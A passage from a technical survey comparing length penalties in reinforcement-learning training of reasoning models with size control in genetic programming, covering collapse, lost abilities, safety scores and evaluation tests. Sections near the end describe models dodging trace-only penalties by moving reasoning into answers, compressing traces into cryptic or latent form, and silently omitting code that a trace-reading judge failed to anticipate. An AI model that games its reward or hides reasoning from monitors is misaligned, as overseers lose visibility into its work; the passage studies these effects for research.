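Staged training can therefore produce an accurate model with fairly short traces. But the two models had different training histories, so the comparison doesn't show that the stages prevented a collapse. A fair test would start from one model and apply the same total amount of constrained training, either in one block or in alternating phases, repeating each schedule several times to count the failed runs.

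### Warning signs

Total reward can rise while output length and accuracy collapse. In the BCR setting with an accuracy weight of 2, a model that writes 4,000 tokens and solves one problem in three receives a reward of 0.89. If it switches to 150-token guesses that are all wrong, it receives 0.97. Developers need to plot accuracy and the length reward separately to see that accuracy is falling as the length reward rises.

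Length can fall without a collapse, since DRPO made answers to grade-school problems much shorter with almost no loss of accuracy. Fixed thresholds can also miss serious losses of accuracy. The larger coefficient that Li, Lou and colleagues tested lowered accuracy on MATH-500 by 27 points, but responses stayed well above 500 tokens, so the run would not count as a collapse under the definition in *Beyond Penalizing Mistakes*. That definition also requires 200 steps of reduced accuracy, so it is better suited to comparing finished experiments than to stopping a run in time.

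Soule and Foster's measure suggests an earlier signal. For each prompt with both right and wrong answers, a trainer can check whether longer rollouts succeed more often. If they do while average length is falling, training is probably removing reasoning the model still needs. With only eight rollouts per prompt, the trainer would need to average over many prompts. This check is an extrapolation from GP, and like the original measure it may be only a partial indicator.

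It may also help to check whether the model still writes more on harder problems. BCR's 1.5-billion-parameter model averaged 1,868 tokens on MATH-500 and 3,173 on AIME 2025. Thinker-Q1.5B, a model that switches between fast and slow reasoning, averaged 760 and 812 tokens on the same benchmarks and solved none of the AIME problems. Yang and colleagues take its low scores as proof that crude length minimisation destroys reasoning. Their table omits the model's accuracy before training, but a response length that hardly changes with difficulty is a reason to look more closely.

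### Whether a collapsed run can recover

The LACONIC run without an exemption for short responses partly recovered, probably because its multiplier fell once the average response was shorter than the budget, which eased the pressure to shorten. The final model was still less accurate and more verbose than the version with the exemption.

Outputs that shrink too early are less likely to recover if the cause remains. In *LLM Reasoning for Subjective Tasks*, changing the reinforcement-learning algorithm did not help a Qwen model recover, although a Mistral model made consistent gains from training. A different algorithm does not fix the underlying problem if a guess still gets as much reward as a reasoned answer.

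In GP, mutation can add new subtrees to a population of tiny programs, but restarting from a new random population often takes little compute. Retraining a language model takes far more. Yang and colleagues report about 200 GPU-hours for their 1.5-billion-parameter model and 720 for the larger one. A trainer who saves regular checkpoints can return to one from before the outputs shrank and continue with a weaker penalty, or none, instead of waiting for the model to relearn reasoning it has almost stopped producing.

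## Abilities lost when outputs get shorter

A length collapse is visible in the training curves, but a model can also lose abilities while its average score stays steady. Suppose a test has 80 easy problems and 20 hard ones. Before training, a model solves 90% of the easy problems and 40% of the hard ones. After training, it solves 95% and 20%. Its score is 80% both times, but it now solves half as many hard problems.

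The average also leaves out anything the test does not measure. A mathematics test that samples one answer per problem can't show whether the model would succeed within several attempts, still refuses harmful requests, still checks its work, or recognises a question that has no answer.

### Accuracy on the hardest problems

LACONIC, DRPO and the tightest StartLux-Decision budget all cost the most accuracy where problems needed long traces. The results of Zeng, Hua and colleagues for TokenProbe, which discourages improbable tokens in long responses, suggest that model size matters too. They trained five models in two ways each. The numbers of AIME 2025 problems solved, out of 30, were:

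| Model | Original | KL version | Advantage version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, 0.6B | 5 | 5 | 2 |
| DeepScaleR, 1.5B | 8 | 6 | 7 |
| Qwen, 4B | 9 | 10 | 9 |
| Phi, 4B | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Qwen, 8B | 10 | 9 | 10 |

The four runs on the two smallest models lost six correct answers in total, while the six runs on the larger models had no net loss. Six is a small number, but the 8,192-token test limit probably cut off many of the original models' answers, so the true losses may be larger.

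Losses on hard problems can also look small because the model had little accuracy to lose. *Selective Latent Thinking* proposes a way to compress reasoning traces, and for comparison it includes a run with an ordinary length penalty. In *Selective Latent Thinking* (2026), 50 steps of GRPO with a fixed price of 0.005 per token changed Llama-3.2-1B as follows:

| Benchmark | Accuracy | Mean tokens | Share of accuracy lost |
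|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 53.9% to 35.6% | 78.4 to 29.4 | 34% |
| GSM-Hard | 15.3% to 8.1% | 97.3 to 39.5 | 47% |
| MultiArith | 97.8% to 83.9% | 41.3 to 17.7 | 14% |
| SVAMP | 64.3% to 54.3% | 40.1 to 16.6 | 16% |

The model went from solving about one GSM-Hard problem in seven to solving one in twelve, although this was the smallest drop of the four in percentage points.

Shortening doesn't always do this much damage. With a coefficient of 0.2, Arora and Zanette cut their 7-billion-parameter model's AIME 2024 responses from about 14,000 tokens to about 9,000, and the model lost 2% in accuracy. They averaged ten responses per problem, but with only 30 problems, a difference of that size could still be due to chance.

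### Success within several attempts

Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k sampled answers is correct. If a model solves a problem with probability p on each independent attempt, then for that problem

$$\text{pass@}k = 1-(1-p)^k$$

Suppose one model solves each of two problems 40% of the time, while another solves one of them 80% of the time and never solves the other. Both have a pass@1 of 40%, but with 16 attempts the first model almost certainly solves both, while the second solves only one.

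The difference matters to anyone who can easily check answers, such as a programmer with a set of tests. It also matters for further training, because a group with no correct answer gives GRPO no signal about correctness.

Length penalties may lower pass@k. *DeepCompress* (2025) finds that shorter responses do better on a single attempt, but longer ones overtake them as k grows. On AIME 2025, this pattern appeared for one of its models only at a larger k, such as 64. The comparison suggests that a model's rare successes tend to be in its longer responses, but it doesn't test how a penalty affects them. One possible mechanism, described in *Entropy-Guided Reasoning Compression* (2025), is that compression makes a model's next-token choices more predictable, while exploration needs them to be less predictable. The paper's method therefore trains for compression and exploration in separate stages.

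Chen, Zhou and Hu (2026), in *Phase-Conditioned Reward Shaping for Token-Efficient LLM Reasoning*, show that two penalised models can tie on single answers and differ on repeated ones. They trained DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B with DECS, an existing token-level length penalty, and with their own variant, PCRS. A small text classifier labels each part of a trace. PCRS then lowers the penalty by up to 10% where the model is setting up the problem or reasoning about its constraints, and raises it by 10% on exactly repeated sentences. Over five pairs of training runs and 1,379 questions, the results were:

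| Penalty | Pass@1 | Pass@16 | Mean tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| DECS | 62.07% | 86.08% | 7,188 |
| PCRS | 62.07% | 87.67% | 6,963 |

The gap in pass@16 is about 22 questions, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.4 to 2.8 percentage points. A developer who looked only at pass@1 would have missed it. The model with shorter responses had the higher pass@16, so what the penalty removes seems to matter as well as how much it removes. But both models had a length penalty, so the comparison doesn't show how either would have done without one.

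*RoRecomp* (2025) reports almost no loss of ability. Its method regroups rollouts for training instead of subtracting a penalty. With a 16,000-token limit, it shortened responses by 3,768 tokens from a GRPO baseline of 7,184, while an explicit penalty shortened them by 1,541. *RoRecomp* presents the negligible change in pass@32 as evidence that the method removes mainly redundant paths, though 32 attempts would rarely reveal the loss of a solution that the model finds once in a thousand tries.

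### Tasks outside the training domain

Length training usually uses mathematics problems, but it changes weights that the model also uses for everything else. Zeng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Shorter, but Still Trustworthy?*, compared shortened models with their originals on tasks that efficiency papers rarely include. HarmBench has 400 harmful requests, and the score is the share of safe responses. The FaithEval questions have no answer in the text that accompanies them, and the model should recognise this. MMLU-ProX tests knowledge in 29 languages. The results for L1-Exact, which learns to hit a stated token budget, were:

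| Starting model | HarmBench | FaithEval | MMLU-ProX |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepScaleR-1.5B | 21.5% to 20.3% | 51.0% to 34.6% | 26.2% to 25.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 30.5% to 29.0% | 60.2% to 56.4% | 35.5% to 39.7% |
| Qwen3-8B | 68.8% to 58.8% | 75.8% to 79.0% | 65.9% to 68.2% |

The same training damaged different abilities in different models. The smallest model became much worse at recognising unanswerable questions. Qwen3-8B improved on that test and in other languages, but gave unsafe responses to about 40 more of the 400 harmful requests in HarmBench. The smaller models may have lost little on HarmBench because they rarely refused to begin with. Qwen3-8B's completion rate on a set of harmful multi-step tasks also rose from 55.5% to 61.7%, but this is weaker evidence because the set has only 176 tasks.

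Zeng, Chen and colleagues compared each L1 model with its original, not with a model given the same mathematics training without length budgets, so some of the change may come from the extra training. Brevity alone may also explain part of the change, because adding "Be concise." to Qwen3-8B's system prompt lowered the model's HarmBench score to 63.0% without any extra training.

They also trained a model on pairs of preferred and rejected responses, using an objective that accounted for safety and the other properties. This training shortened Qwen3-8B's reasoning by 19.3%. Its HarmBench score fell by 3.8 points, and its FaithEval and MMLU-ProX scores each fell by less than one point. On two other starting models, the method improved all three scores.

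Their summary score can hide a loss. It squares the ratio of new accuracy to old and multiplies the result by the square root of the ratio of old length to new. A pruned version of QwQ-32B-Preview gave safe responses to 54.2% of the HarmBench requests, down from 64.2%, but still scored 1.02, a slight net gain, because its responses were about half as long.

A LessWrong post, *side effects of length penalty in rl*, reports milder effects. Luc Feron and a co-author trained Qwen3-4B on 2,400 mathematics problems for 100 steps, using Arora and Zanette's reward, and ran the same training without the penalty for comparison. With a coefficient of 0.4, accuracy on AIME 2025 held up. On 2,500 requests involving fraud and deception, the model gave more terse refusals and fewer explained ones, but complied about as often as before. On 100 ordinary chat prompts, a language-model judge found no clear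 change in hallucination, confusion, tone or the amount of information.

These results don't contradict the fall in HarmBench scores, since the models, rewards and requests all differed. The difference in rewards may matter because L1-Exact's reward is higher for a wrong answer of the requested length than for one of another length, while Arora and Zanette's reward doesn't depend on the length of wrong answers.

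### Checking and backtracking

Shorter traces contain fewer checks of earlier steps, including some useful ones. A penalty on total length does not distinguish useful checks from redundant ones. Zeng, Hua and colleagues tracked the word "Wait" through one trace that contained both kinds. After "Wait" at token 54, the model checked its work and found that it had misread the problem. After "Wait" at token 1,273, it reopened a step it had already confirmed, which added about 700 tokens.

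After training, Arora and Zanette's models backtracked an average of 6.39 times per answer on MATH-500, down from 19.14. Shorter answers have less room for backtracking, so the count alone doesn't show a change in habits. *side effects of length penalty in rl* therefore measures uses of "wait" per token. This rate also fell on the training problems. For a typical prompt, the longest correct rollout had a higher rate than the shortest, so the penalty was selecting against backtracking as well as length. The rate hardly changed in answers to multiple-choice questions outside mathematics where the model had followed a misleading hint.

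*Just Enough Thinking* concludes that its adaptive penalty removes repeated verification and redundant exploration while keeping structured problem-solving. That would be harmless on problems the model gets right either way, but the penalty may also remove checks on tasks that need them.

The LessWrong post tested the models on a text of about 2,500 tokens with one misspelling, asking for the number of errors. The original Qwen3-4B went through the text word by word and was right in 94 of 100 trials. The penalised model was right in 84, and in half of its failures it had judged whole paragraphs at a time and found no errors. The difference is about 2.3 standard errors, so part of the drop could be chance. Part could also come from the mathematics training, because the comparison was with the original model before that training.

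Another shortcut appeared in tasks that asked the model to reorganise a piece of code and return it in full. After 100 steps at a coefficient of 0.4 and 60 more at 0.6, the model scored much worse on two of these tasks. It made the requested change correctly but often stopped before copying out the unchanged methods that came later. Performance recovered fully when the code was reordered so that a later method needed an edit. The model could still do the difficult part of the task, but a user who pasted its answer into a project would have lost working code.

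### Calibration

A well-calibrated model is right about 70% of the time when it is 70% confident. Papers on length control seldom measure calibration. Of the experiments above, FaithEval comes closest to measuring it, because a model that answers an unanswerable question is overconfident. By that measure, L1's training made the 1.5-billion-parameter model much more overconfident and the 8-billion-parameter model slightly less overconfident.

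Users can also treat agreement among samples as a sign of confidence, but the results of Nohara and colleagues imply that shortening can make this sign misleading. Samples from their models with intermediate-length outputs agreed more often than samples from the most verbose ones, but the most common answer was correct less often. In the example that introduced mode leakage, the short-winded model gives its most common answer 80% of the time and is right on only half the problems, so judging by agreement makes it overconfident. The long-winded model is underconfident, since its most common answer is right on both problems but appears only 45% of the time. Real differences are much smaller, and if a verbose model starts out underconfident, some shortening could improve its calibration.

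### When shortening costs little

Larger models can often shorten their outputs more before losing accuracy. In *Fast on the Easy, Deep on the Hard* (2025), a 7-billion-parameter model could cut its reasoning on grade-school problems by up to 90% and still reach correct answers, while a 1.5-billion-parameter model shortened far less. The paper describes a minimum length, set by the model's capacity, below which accuracy drops sharply. Arora and Zanette found a similar difference before any length training. On MATH, the 7-billion-parameter model scored about 93% with 4,000 tokens, and the 1.5-billion-parameter model scored about 84.5% with 5,200. Larger models don't always lose less, though, and Qwen3-8B had the largest fall on HarmBench.

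A verbose model also has more it can safely cut. Llama-3.2-1B already answered GSM8K problems in 78 tokens, so there was little padding to remove. But *Making Small Language Models Efficient Reasoners* tested penalties on models that already wrote short traces, as well as on one that wrote long ones, and accuracy stayed good at suitable penalty strengths. Its penalty subtracted at most 0.1 from a response's reward. The length penalty in the Llama run subtracted 0.39 from the reward for an average GSM8K response, and it applied to wrong answers as well as right ones.

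Stopping early enough may matter as much as choosing the right penalty strength. *Implicit Compression Regularization* (2026) tracked whether shorter rollouts were more likely to be correct than longer ones for the same prompt. Early in training they often were, so the penalty and the accuracy reward pushed in the same direction. Later the link weakened, and further shortening began to remove needed reasoning. A larger penalty coefficient also reduced accuracy more for the same reduction in length.

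The Llama figures fit this account. The run also reported results at step 30, which makes it possible to compare early and late cuts:

| Benchmark | Points lost per token cut, steps 0–30 | Points lost per token cut, steps 30–50 |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 0.41 | 0.32 |
| GSM-Hard | 0.08 | 0.20 |
| MultiArith | 0.41 | 0.83 |
| SVAMP | 0.25 | 0.70 |

On three of the four benchmarks, each token removed later cost at least twice as much accuracy.

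A more selective penalty may also help. *Stepwise Penalization for Length-Efficient Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) estimates how much each step raises the probability of the correct answer and puts most of the penalty on steps that contribute little. It reports 64.3% shorter reasoning and 5.7% higher accuracy than the base model. As in other comparisons with a model that had no further training, some of the gain may come from the training itself rather than the penalty.

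### Meeting a token count without doing less

If a length penalty counts only the tokens in the reasoning trace, the model can avoid most of it by moving its reasoning into the final answer. With a penalty of 0.0001 per trace token, a response with a 3,000-token trace and a 200-token answer loses 0.3 in reward, while one with a 200-token trace and a 3,000-token answer loses only 0.02. Both responses total 3,200 tokens, so the user waits just as long and pays just as much.

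Trace and answer lengths can diverge, as they did in the unpenalised run in *Zero Reinforcement Learning Towards General Domains*, so one is a poor guide to the other. That run doesn't show that penalising traces would shift work into answers. Penalising the length of the whole response, as the LessWrong experiments did, prevents a model from avoiding the penalty that way. But it also creates pressure to shorten the answer, which may be why their model left out code.

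A model can also shorten its reasoning trace by putting more into each token. It could drop connecting words, replace sentences with symbols, or use abbreviations that make sense only within the trace. The reasoning would stay the same, but people would find it harder to follow. Latent reasoning goes further by moving steps into the model's internal states, where a reader can't see them.

### Effects on monitoring

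People who monitor a model want its trace to show what led to the answer. *side effects of length penalty in rl* tests whether traces do this with 5,000 multiple-choice questions, each asked with and without a hint, such as a professor's opinion. Among answers that switched to the hinted choice, the share whose traces gave the hint as a reason rose as training shortened the model's responses. About 59% of this rise remained after accounting for the change in length.

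Arora and Zanette had reported the opposite for their own models, based on a search for words such as "Stanford" and "professor". A trace can contain those words while rejecting the professor's view. In the LessWrong rescoring of those models, which judged whether the reasoning depended on the hint, the share of traces that did also rose with the penalty. The result holds for three small models and relies on a language model as judge. It also doesn't extend to everything a monitor might look for. In the coding task, a judge that read the traces could not detect that the model was about to leave out methods.

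### Whether smaller programs generalise better

In GP, controlling program size might save computation and also help programs generalise to inputs the search did not use, because large programs have more room to fit chance patterns in the training data.

In *Tarpeian Bloat Control and Generalization Accuracy* (2005), Mahler, Robilliard and Fonlupt tested the random rejection of programs of above-average size on symbolic regression. The method improved generalisation on some problems and reduced it on others. They concluded that using it blindly is not safe, although careful settings may help in some cases.

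Naik and Dabhi (2013), in *Improving Generalization Ability of Genetic Programming*, compared four size controls on six regression problems, with 40 runs each. On a problem with five variables, the Tarpeian method with a rejection rate of 0.5 produced trees of about 14 nodes, while direct bucketing produced trees of 33 to 35. The smaller trees had slightly lower fitness, at 0.0466 compared with about 0.0487, where higher is better. Despite the paper's title, Naik and Dabhi judged the methods by fitness and tree size, which can't show whether the smaller trees would do better or worse on new data. The paper also lists the same Tarpeian figures for two different problems, so at least one set must be wrong.

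Part of the difficulty is that size is a poor measure of complexity, as later GP work has argued. `(sin (* 1000 x))` has only four nodes, but its output swings up and down hundreds of times between x = 0 and x = 3, so it could pass close to a few training points and be badly wrong between them. By contrast, the padded nine-node program from the earlier examples always gives the same output as `(* x x)`, so the two generalise equally well. Removing inert code therefore can't improve generalisation by itself, although a size limit may help or hurt by changing which programs the search finds.

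### Tests that would reveal a hidden loss

The most useful addition to an experiment is a matched control run without a length penalty, because ordinary reinforcement learning also changes what a model can solve, and a developer could mistakenly blame the penalty for those changes. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) sampled 1,024 answers to each AIME question before and after mathematics training. The number of questions that a Qwen model solved at least once fell from 27 to 25 on AIME 2024 and rose from 23 to 25 on AIME 2025. For a Gemma model, the number fell from 20 to 18 on AIME 2025.

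Even 1,024 samples leave some doubt about rare successes. Of the two AIME 2024 questions that the Qwen model seemed to lose, it had originally answered one correctly three times and the other once. If its true success rates stayed at three and one in 1,024, it would still fail every attempt in a second set of 1,024 about 5% of the time on the first question and 37% on the second. One of the AIME 2025 gains, from no correct answers to 24, is far too large to be explained by sampling chance.

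A developer can find losses on hard problems by grouping the test problems by how often the original model solves them and reporting accuracy for each group. The original model's score for each group should come from new samples, not the ones used to form the groups. Otherwise, some problems will be grouped as hard only because the original model was unlucky on them, and the model trained to give shorter outputs will appear to improve on them even if it is no better.

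The test set also needs tasks that length training did not reward, such as harmful requests, unanswerable questions, careful proofreading and copying long text in full. The developer should count trace and answer tokens separately. The developer should also count characters, because a fall in tokens without a similar fall in characters would suggest that the model has only changed its wording.

Token counts are not a good test of readability. *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* (2026) includes brevity among its measures, so a compressed trace would score better on that measure even if it were cryptic. The paper also tests whether a weaker model can continue a partial trace. *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training* (2026) uses a related test, in which another model reads a trace that stops before the answer and predicts where the reasoning is heading. Running either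 test on the same model before and after length training could show whether its traces had become harder to follow.

When a score falls, the developer can give the model a larger budget or ask it to work step by step. In the spelling test, asking for step-by-step work brought back the word-by-word method. The penalised model could still check every word but no longer did so by default, which is much easier to fix than a lost ability.

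## How far the comparison between the two fields holds

Most controls on program size in genetic programming have a rough counterpart in the training of reasoning models:

| GP control | Nearest language-model control | What matches | What differs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear parsimony pressure | Fixed price per token | One coefficient sets how much quality a unit of length is worth | GRPO's standardisation can cancel the coefficient |
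| Covariant parsimony pressure | LACONIC | The price changes during the run to control average size | GP calculates the price from the population, while LACONIC adjusts it after each miss |
| Lexicographic pressure | Penalties on correct answers only | Size matters only among outputs of equal quality | GP also prefers the smaller of two failures |
| Bucketing | QGLAS | Small differences in quality count for little | QGLAS gives a bonus for brevity only to good responses |
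| Depth limit | Truncation at a cap | Outputs over the limit fail | GP rejects a complete program, while truncation leaves a response unfinished |
| Tarpeian method | GFPO | Some long outputs drop out | The Tarpeian method rejects at random and before evaluation |
| Pareto selection | Several models with different penalty strengths | The user can choose among trade-offs | GP finds them in one run |
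| Operator equalisation | L1's stated budgets | The user chooses the size | GP enforces the size, while L1 only approximates it |
| Code editing | Penalties on redundant reasoning | The control targets only surplus material | Editing leaves a program's behaviour unchanged |

These pairings are not from the papers discussed here. The closest thing to a shared theory is Langdon and colleagues' claim that growth is inherent in any search over variable-length outputs unless a bias counteracts it. Taken literally, the claim covers reinforcement learning too. But Qwen2.5-VL-7B-Instruct's responses became shorter under GSPO without any length control, which fits the claim only if GSPO's uneven clipping counts as such a bias. A theory that can explain both growth and shrinkage this way predicts little about a new training method, so comparing how the controls work is more useful.

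### One model instead of a population

A GP population can hold both a 5-node program and a 50-node program, and shortening one doesn't change the other. A language model uses the same weights for every prompt, so an update that shortens its answers to arithmetic questions can also shorten its answers to olympiad problems.

A simplified model shows how large this side effect could be. Suppose a language model writes in blocks of 500 tokens and has a fixed chance of stopping after each block. On an easy prompt the chance is 50%, so the average response has 1,000 tokens. On a hard prompt it is 10%, which gives an average of 5,000. Now suppose that training on the easy prompt raises the log-odds of stopping by 1, and that the whole change carries over to the hard prompt:

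| Prompt | Chance of stopping | Average length |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 50% to 73% | 1,000 to 684 tokens |
| Hard | 10% to 23% | 5,000 to 2,155 tokens |

The easy answers lose about a third of their length and the hard ones more than half, although the training included no hard prompts.

Real models can learn different habits for different prompts, so only part of the change caused by a length penalty carries over from one kind of prompt to another. Arora and Zanette's penalty, for example, shortened grade-school answers far more than olympiad ones. In the LessWrong experiments, the lower rate of "wait" hardly carried over to hinted questions outside mathematics, but brevity seemed to spread to the coding tasks. A developer can't easily tell in advance which habits will spread. GP users rarely face this problem, because a run usually evolves programs for a single task and the fitness tests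 cover that task.

GP programs depend partly on one another because crossover builds new programs from old ones. If tiny programs take over, the whole population has little code left to build from. A user can still save a good program and keep it unchanged however the run develops. A trainer can also save a checkpoint of a language model, but going back to it restores the old verbosity along with the lost ability.

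### Rank and the size of a lead

Tournament selection depends only on which program scores better, while a policy gradient (the kind of update that GRPO makes) also depends on how much better. Take four correct answers with a price of 0.0001 per token. Three have 1,000, 2,000 and 3,000 tokens, and the fourth has either 4,000 or 9,000. The tournament column assumes that each tournament draws two answers, with repeats allowed:

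| Answer | Chance of winning a tournament | Advantage if the longest has 4,000 tokens | Advantage if the longest has 9,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 tokens | 43.75% | +1.34 | +0.88 |
| 2,000 tokens | 31.25% | +0.45 | +0.56 |
| 3,000 tokens | 18.75% | −0.45 | +0.24 |
| Longest | 6.25% | −1.34 | −1.69 |

Making the longest answer even longer doesn't affect the tournament, because the order stays the same, but in GRPO it changes the training signal for the 3,000-token answer from negative to positive.

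In a GP tournament, a change in the coefficient has no effect unless it reverses the order of two programs. Like a tournament, GRPO's standardisation removes the overall scale of the rewards, but it keeps their relative spacing, so a change in the coefficient can have an effect even when the order stays the same. Luke and Panait's finding that linear pressure worked with a wide range of coefficients is therefore a poor guide to how carefully a trainer must choose a length penalty per token.

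Losing also has different consequences in the two fields. The third-ranked program in this example still has a 56% chance of becoming a parent at least once in four tournaments, and if it doesn't, it just has no children. By contrast, a negative advantage lowers the probability of the 3,000-token answer, including any sound steps it shares with better answers.

A trainer could copy GP more closely by replacing rewards with ranks before calculating advantages. One unusually long response would no longer affect how the others compare with the average. However, when every answer in a group is correct, a difference of ten tokens would count as much as a difference of thousands, so the model would face strong pressure to make trivial cuts.

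### Inert code and surplus reasoning

An editor can cut the padded program `(+ (* x x) (* 0 (+ x 9)))` to `(* x x)` without changing its output, because the second term is always 0.

Reasoning traces have no equivalent proof. A language model computes each new token from the tokens before it, so deleting a sentence changes the input to everything that follows. A sentence that looks redundant to a reader may still make the right answer more likely, either through what it states or through the computation involved in writing it. The model can use its internal results from earlier tokens when it produces later ones, so a repeated check could help even if its wording adds no new information.

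A researcher can test this by intervening in a finished trace:

- Cutting the trace after its first complete answer and asking for a final answer would show whether the rest changes the result.
- Deleting a passage from the middle and letting the model continue would show whether later steps depend on it.
- Replacing the passage with filler of the same length would help separate the effect of its content from the effect of the extra computation.

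Budget forcing, which cuts reasoning off at a limit, was much less accurate than L1 at small budgets. Part of that difference comes from L1's training, but the result suggests that cutting a solution off midway often removes work the model needs.

The text after the first complete answer appears much less important, since Chang and colleagues found that first and final answers matched 95.8% of the time on MATH-500. If a cut at that point made the model give its first answer, at most 4.2% of its final answers would change. Accuracy would fall by 4.2 points if the later text had corrected a wrong answer in every one of those cases, and would stay the same if it had spoiled right answers as often as it corrected wrong ones. The 95.8% figure comes from observing complete traces, so it can't show which case is closer to the truth.

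The length limit in testing is closer to an experiment, because it cut off many responses that already contained the right answer. Chang and colleagues sampled 16 responses per problem from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B with a limit of 8,192 tokens. On AMC, 564 of 1,328 responses never finished their reasoning, and 41% of those contained an expression equal to the correct answer. On average, 64.5% of the text in these responses came after that expression.

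Their figures make it possible to estimate how much accuracy the model lost in this way. The table compares the loss with the change in accuracy after they trained the model to write less after its answer:

| Benchmark | Unfinished responses containing the right answer, as a share of all responses | Change in accuracy after training |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 8.3% | +9.8 points |
| AMC | 17.5% | +18.1 points |
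| MATH-500 | 2.0% | −0.4 points |

The gains on AIME and AMC are about what the model would have achieved by stopping and reporting answers it had already written. On MATH-500, where few responses ran out of space, accuracy fell slightly. The model may have written some of the correct answers before settling on them, and the gains may not have come from the problems where those answers appeared. Even so, most of the improvement probably came from finishing in time rather than from better reasoning. The extra text affected the result by using up the space the model needed to give its answer.

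This evidence concerns mathematics problems with short final answers. Chang and colleagues distinguish rechecking a finished answer from checking intermediate steps, and do not claim that all verification is useless. In the LessWrong spelling test, checking each word was the task itself.

### Editing inert code out of programs

Removing code that has no effect on a program's output may not stop the program from growing. Soule and colleagues compared deleting this non-functional code with penalising longer programs. Without either control, programs grew indefinitely, mostly by adding non-functional code. When the system deleted that code, programs still grew by adding functional code that never ran. Only the length penalty appeared to limit their size.

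Suppose a program contains "if x is greater than 9, return A, otherwise return x", where A is a large subtree. If the tests use only the values 0 to 3, A never runs and can grow without affecting fitness. An editor that removes only multiplications by zero would leave A in place. A stricter editor could delete everything that didn't run during the tests, but the program would then fail on inputs greater than 9.

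Editing can also lead to premature convergence, in which a population settles on one kind of program before finding a good one. Duplicate code may be useful to the search even if it adds nothing to a program's fitness. In *Collective adaptation*, Haynes (1998) studied coding segments, the parts of a candidate solution that contribute to its fitness, and found that duplicating them gave the search a back-up. If crossover destroys one copy, another may survive. Editing out duplicates would remove this protection. Haynes also stored segments in a shared memory outside the candidates, which let the search represent partial solutions larger than a single candidate could realistically hold.

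A reasoning trace does not pass through crossover, so repeated text does not protect it the way a duplicate segment protects a program in GP. A second derivation can still act as a back-up if the model made a mistake in the first, but it can only improve the answer the user receives, whereas the duplicate segment benefits later generations.

### Penalising only the text after the answer

The language-model control closest to code editing is APR (Anchor-based Process Reward), the method of Chang and colleagues. Its reward is

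$$R=c\,(1-\beta L_{\text{tail}})$$

where c is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and L_tail is the number of reasoning tokens after the final answer first appears. The trainer finds that point with a rule. It looks for the earliest sentence that contains an expression equal to the final answer, and that either uses the language of a conclusion or comes just before a sentence of checking. If no sentence qualifies, the response has no penalty. The rule works only when answers are easy to recognise, and the team removed about 7,000 of its 40,000 training problems because the rule struggled with them.

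The reward for a check depends on its result. If the check finds an error and the model changes its answer, the check is not penalized, because the new answer appears after it. If the check finds no error, it counts as redundant. But the model has to start checking before the result is known. An inert branch in GP involves no such uncertainty, because a branch multiplied by zero always contributes zero.

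This reward favours brief checks over long ones but does not eliminate checking. Let p be the chance that the first answer is right and q the chance that a check of L tokens turns a wrong answer into a right one. The expected reward is p for stopping and p(1 − βL) + q for checking, so a check is worthwhile only if q is greater than pβL. With p at 0.85 and β at 0.0002, a 1,400-token check would have to repair 24% of all answers, although only 15% are wrong. If checks repair 4.2% of answers, the maximum consistent with the MATH-500 figure, they are worthwhile up to about 250 tokens.

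Chang and colleagues compared APR with several released models under the same 8,192-token limit. The averages over their five mathematics benchmarks include:

| Model | 1.5B | 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 44.7%, 5,195 tokens | 55.2%, 4,931 tokens |
| Arora and Zanette | 47.6%, 4,060 tokens | 59.2%, 4,041 tokens |
| L1-Max | 51.4%, 2,436 tokens | 60.8%, 2,773 tokens |
| DLER | 54.9%, 2,508 tokens | 64.6%, 2,196 tokens |
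| APR | 52.0%, 2,449 tokens | 61.6%, 2,137 tokens |

APR is reported to be on the Pareto front at both sizes. These averages support that, but APR's responses are about 60 tokens shorter than DLER's, and DLER is three points more accurate. DLER controls length only by capping the whole response, so targeting redundant text, as APR does, brought no clear benefit over a simple cap with a well-tuned training recipe.

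On the smaller models, 14.2% of the reasoning that remained under APR came after the final answer first appeared, compared with 23.0% under DLER. Given the average reasoning lengths, that leaves roughly 1,730 tokens up to the answer for APR and 1,640 for DLER. DLER was more accurate even though it seems to have kept slightly less of the derivation.

Controls on total length also remove a larger share of the reasoning after the answer than of the reasoning before it. In the original 1.5-billion-parameter model, about 40% of the reasoning came after the answer. In the versions trained with Arora and Zanette's method, LASER or DLER, the share was between 20% and 23%. Ordinary reinforcement learning can cut selectively like this without a special rule, because traces that omit a necessary step earn less reward than traces that omit a needless check.

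APR used training compute efficiently. Its 1.5-billion-parameter model trained for 250 steps, compared with 820 for L1-Max, and used half as many rollouts per problem, even though L1-Max started from a stronger model. APR's total output length also fell by 53%, more than removing a 40% tail would achieve, so training probably shortened derivations too. DAPO's separate penalty for responses near the length limit may have contributed to this.

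### Adjusting the penalty by type of reasoning

Chen and colleagues use a broader definition of useful text. Their method, PCRS, adjusts the token penalties of DECS by up to 10%. Its classifier distinguishes between setting up the reasoning, carrying out calculations and revising the approach, but by default PCRS lowers the penalty only for the first. It raises the penalty for exact repetitions.

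These adjustments are small. If the padded response width in the formula equals the 16,384-token training limit, a 7,000-token response loses about 0.043 at each penalised position, and a 10% discount changes that by 0.004. Normalising the rewards can enlarge the difference when all responses to a prompt have similar scores.

The repetition rule is the part most like code editing. A sentence counts as repeated if it matches an earlier one and contains at least eight words, numbers or operators. The team also trained a version with only this rule:

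| Training | Mean tokens | Pass@16 |
|---|---|---|
| DECS | 7,188 | 86.08% |
| Repetition penalty only | 7,178 | 86.15% |
| Full PCRS | 6,963 | 87.67% |

Penalising repetition alone shortened the output by ten tokens. The extra penalty may have been too small to matter, or most of the redundant text may have used different wording each time. Either way, removing exact duplicates explains almost none of the benefit of PCRS.

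It is less clear why the full method works. The discount that makes the difference reduces a penalty, yet the model's responses became shorter. Chen and colleagues note that normalisation lets a change at one position affect the advantages of other responses, so the discount may strengthen the pressure elsewhere. Better set-up might also save work later. The classifier is also imperfect, with an average F1 score of 0.72 on 585 held-out passages, where 1 would mean full agreement with the reference labels.

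### Using probability to identify redundant text

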